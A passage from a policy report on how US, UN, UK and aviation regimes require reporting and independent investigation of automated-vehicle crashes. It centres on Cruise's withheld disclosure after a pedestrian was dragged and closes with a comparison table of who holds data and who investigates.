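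The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million. The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of that amount. The suspension was a stronger deterrent than the fines. Koopman argues that the disclosure failure, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

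### What companies must report in the United States

Cruise had to file its reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required makers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. The order applies to automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a company in 2023 had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day.

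The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on 16 June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the change as a significant easing. Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A company that learns something materially new about certain items has a month to update its report.

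The longer deadline probably makes reports little or no less accurate. Cruise met the one-day deadline with a report that left out the most important fact, and a company with five days has less excuse for such an omission. However, investigators may start later, when witnesses remember less and the car may already be back in service.

The order's present status is less clear. NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to collect these reports. Early in 2026 NHTSA planned to request an extension of its current approval, but in a later notice it requested a three-year "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. US law generally protects people from penalties for ignoring a federal data request that lacks valid approval, so a gap could weaken enforcement. It is unclear whether the budget office has granted the request. Companies have kept filing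 reports, and the order still appears to be in force in December 2026. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's work.

A company can keep its description of a crash out of the public copy of a report by claiming that it is confidential business information, as Tesla did until May 2026. Outsiders then see little more than the date, place and type of damage. NHTSA can still read the full text, so redaction mainly stops other companies, researchers and city officials from learning from the crash.

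Even an unredacted description contains only what the company chose to write. After NHTSA's investigation, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added necessary details to four of them. NHTSA also warns that companies have sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. Gaps in Tesla's telemetry mean that the company never learns of some crashes.

The order's largest omission is failures that don't end in a crash. It did not require Waymo to report any of its known school bus violations, because none ended in a collision. California requires more reporting for robotaxis, and the CPUC has expanded its rules on reporting incidents and stopped cars.

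### What a recorder would have shown

In the United States, the event data recorders in most new cars have normally covered the 5 seconds before a crash. NHTSA adopted a rule in December 2024 that extends this to 20 seconds, but carmakers do not have to comply until 2027 at the earliest.

In the Cruise crash, a recording of the 5 seconds before the impact would have started after the woman had left the car's lane. A 20-second recording would also have shown the car accelerating while she was in front of it. Neither would have included the dragging, because an ordinary recorder saves only a fraction of a second after the impact. Hitting a pedestrian may not trigger the recorder, since the car loses little speed.

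A separate type of recorder logs the automation's actions, such as when it was on, when it requested a takeover and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. UN Regulation No. 157 already requires one for Level 3 lane keeping. Such a recorder would help settle whether the human or the car was driving, as in the disputed Tesla crashes. In San Francisco nobody doubted that the car was driving, but investigators needed the sensor data, the map and the software's reasoning to explain why it set off again, and Cruise held all of these.

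### The UN regulation and the UK's inspectors

The in-service monitoring in the United Nations rules of June 2026 covers more than crashes. Manufacturers would report safety problems to the authority that approved their system, promptly if the problems are serious and periodically otherwise. This could reveal a failure such as the school bus violations before anyone is hurt, provided the manufacturer recognises it as a safety problem.

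These duties do not yet apply. A new UN regulation normally takes effect about six months after countries are formally notified, so this one should enter into force around January 2027 in the countries that apply it. The United States is not one of them, and NHTSA would have to write the parallel text into US rules before it took effect there.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with what went wrong at Cruise by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents, enter premises and demand evidence. It states that their role is to find and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability.

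The two approaches may conflict, because engineers are more likely to be candid with a no-blame inspector, but less likely to be if they fear that a colleague will be prosecuted over the same facts. The Act limits how others can use what inspectors collect, and its success will depend partly on whether engineers trust those limits.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations, and the government aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The inspectors do not appear to have begun work by December 2026, so their work cannot yet be judged.

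### How the systems compare

Aviation is the model people most often propose for automated cars. Under the international rules for air accidents, an independent body investigates solely to prevent another accident. Its investigators take charge of the flight recorders, and the manufacturer and airline lend experts but don't control the findings. The body then publishes a report with safety recommendations.

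| | US rules for automated cars | UN regulation | UK Act | Aviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force in December 2026? | Apparently, with approval to collect data under renewal | Not yet | Partly. Inspectors not yet at work | Yes |
| Who holds the log? | The company | The company, with some data stored in the car | The company, but inspectors can demand it | Investigators take the recorders |
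| Who must be told? | NHTSA, and state agencies in some states | The approval authority | The government | The national investigation body |
| Who investigates? | The company, NHTSA for defects, and the NTSB if it chooses | The manufacturer, overseen by the authority | No-blame inspectors | An independent body |
| Who checks the repair? | The company, and NHTSA if it has doubts | The approval authority | The government as regulator | The aviation regulator |

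The US arrangement is weakest on the last point. A company can install new software without NHTSA's approval, and NHTSA may examine the repair only when failures continue, as it did with Waymo's school bus recall. NHTSA was more thorough when it investigated sudden braking by Cruise's cars. It analysed data from 7,632 hard-braking events and collected information from five other companies, according to Smart Cities Dive. Even then, Cruise itself demonstrated the new software, at two meetings in 2024, though NHTSA still requested a recall before closing the case.

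An independent body can examine a company's management as well as its software, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. After the San Francisco crash, the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both considered Cruise's wider safety practices outside their remit, so their reports contain little about why the company had removed the safety drivers or whether its remote staff was properly trained.

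Companies may object that an investigation would expose trade secrets, and footage from robotaxis also shows passengers and bystanders. Aviation investigators publish their findings but keep some material confidential, especially recordings of pilots' voices. Exponent's annex suggests that the same approach could work for cars. Even with whole pages blacked out, it explains the misread impact, the map error and the timing well enough for another company to test its own cars for the same failure. Because the redactions still prevent outsiders from checking parts of the reasoning, someone independent needs to see the full version.

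Cost and delay are more serious objections. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its Tempe investigation, and a robotaxi company may replace its software many times in that period. Preliminary findings could reach other companies within weeks, but a thorough account of management failures will take longer.

Investigating every minor event is impractical. Waymo and Zoox alone have filed more than 2,700 crash reports, many of them about light contacts. At ten cases a year, one investigator would need 270 years to work through those reports. Aviation investigators do not attempt this either. They reserve their largest inquiries for major accidents, and in the United States NASA runs a confidential system for pilots and others to report lesser problems.

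Automated cars need a different way of choosing which incidents to investigate, because the severity of an injury is a poor guide to the harm a software fault could cause later. The school bus violations hurt nobody, but they involved a fault shared by thousands of cars. An investigator with limited staff would learn more from studying new kinds of failure, and old ones that return after a repair, than from studying every crash that sets off an airbag.
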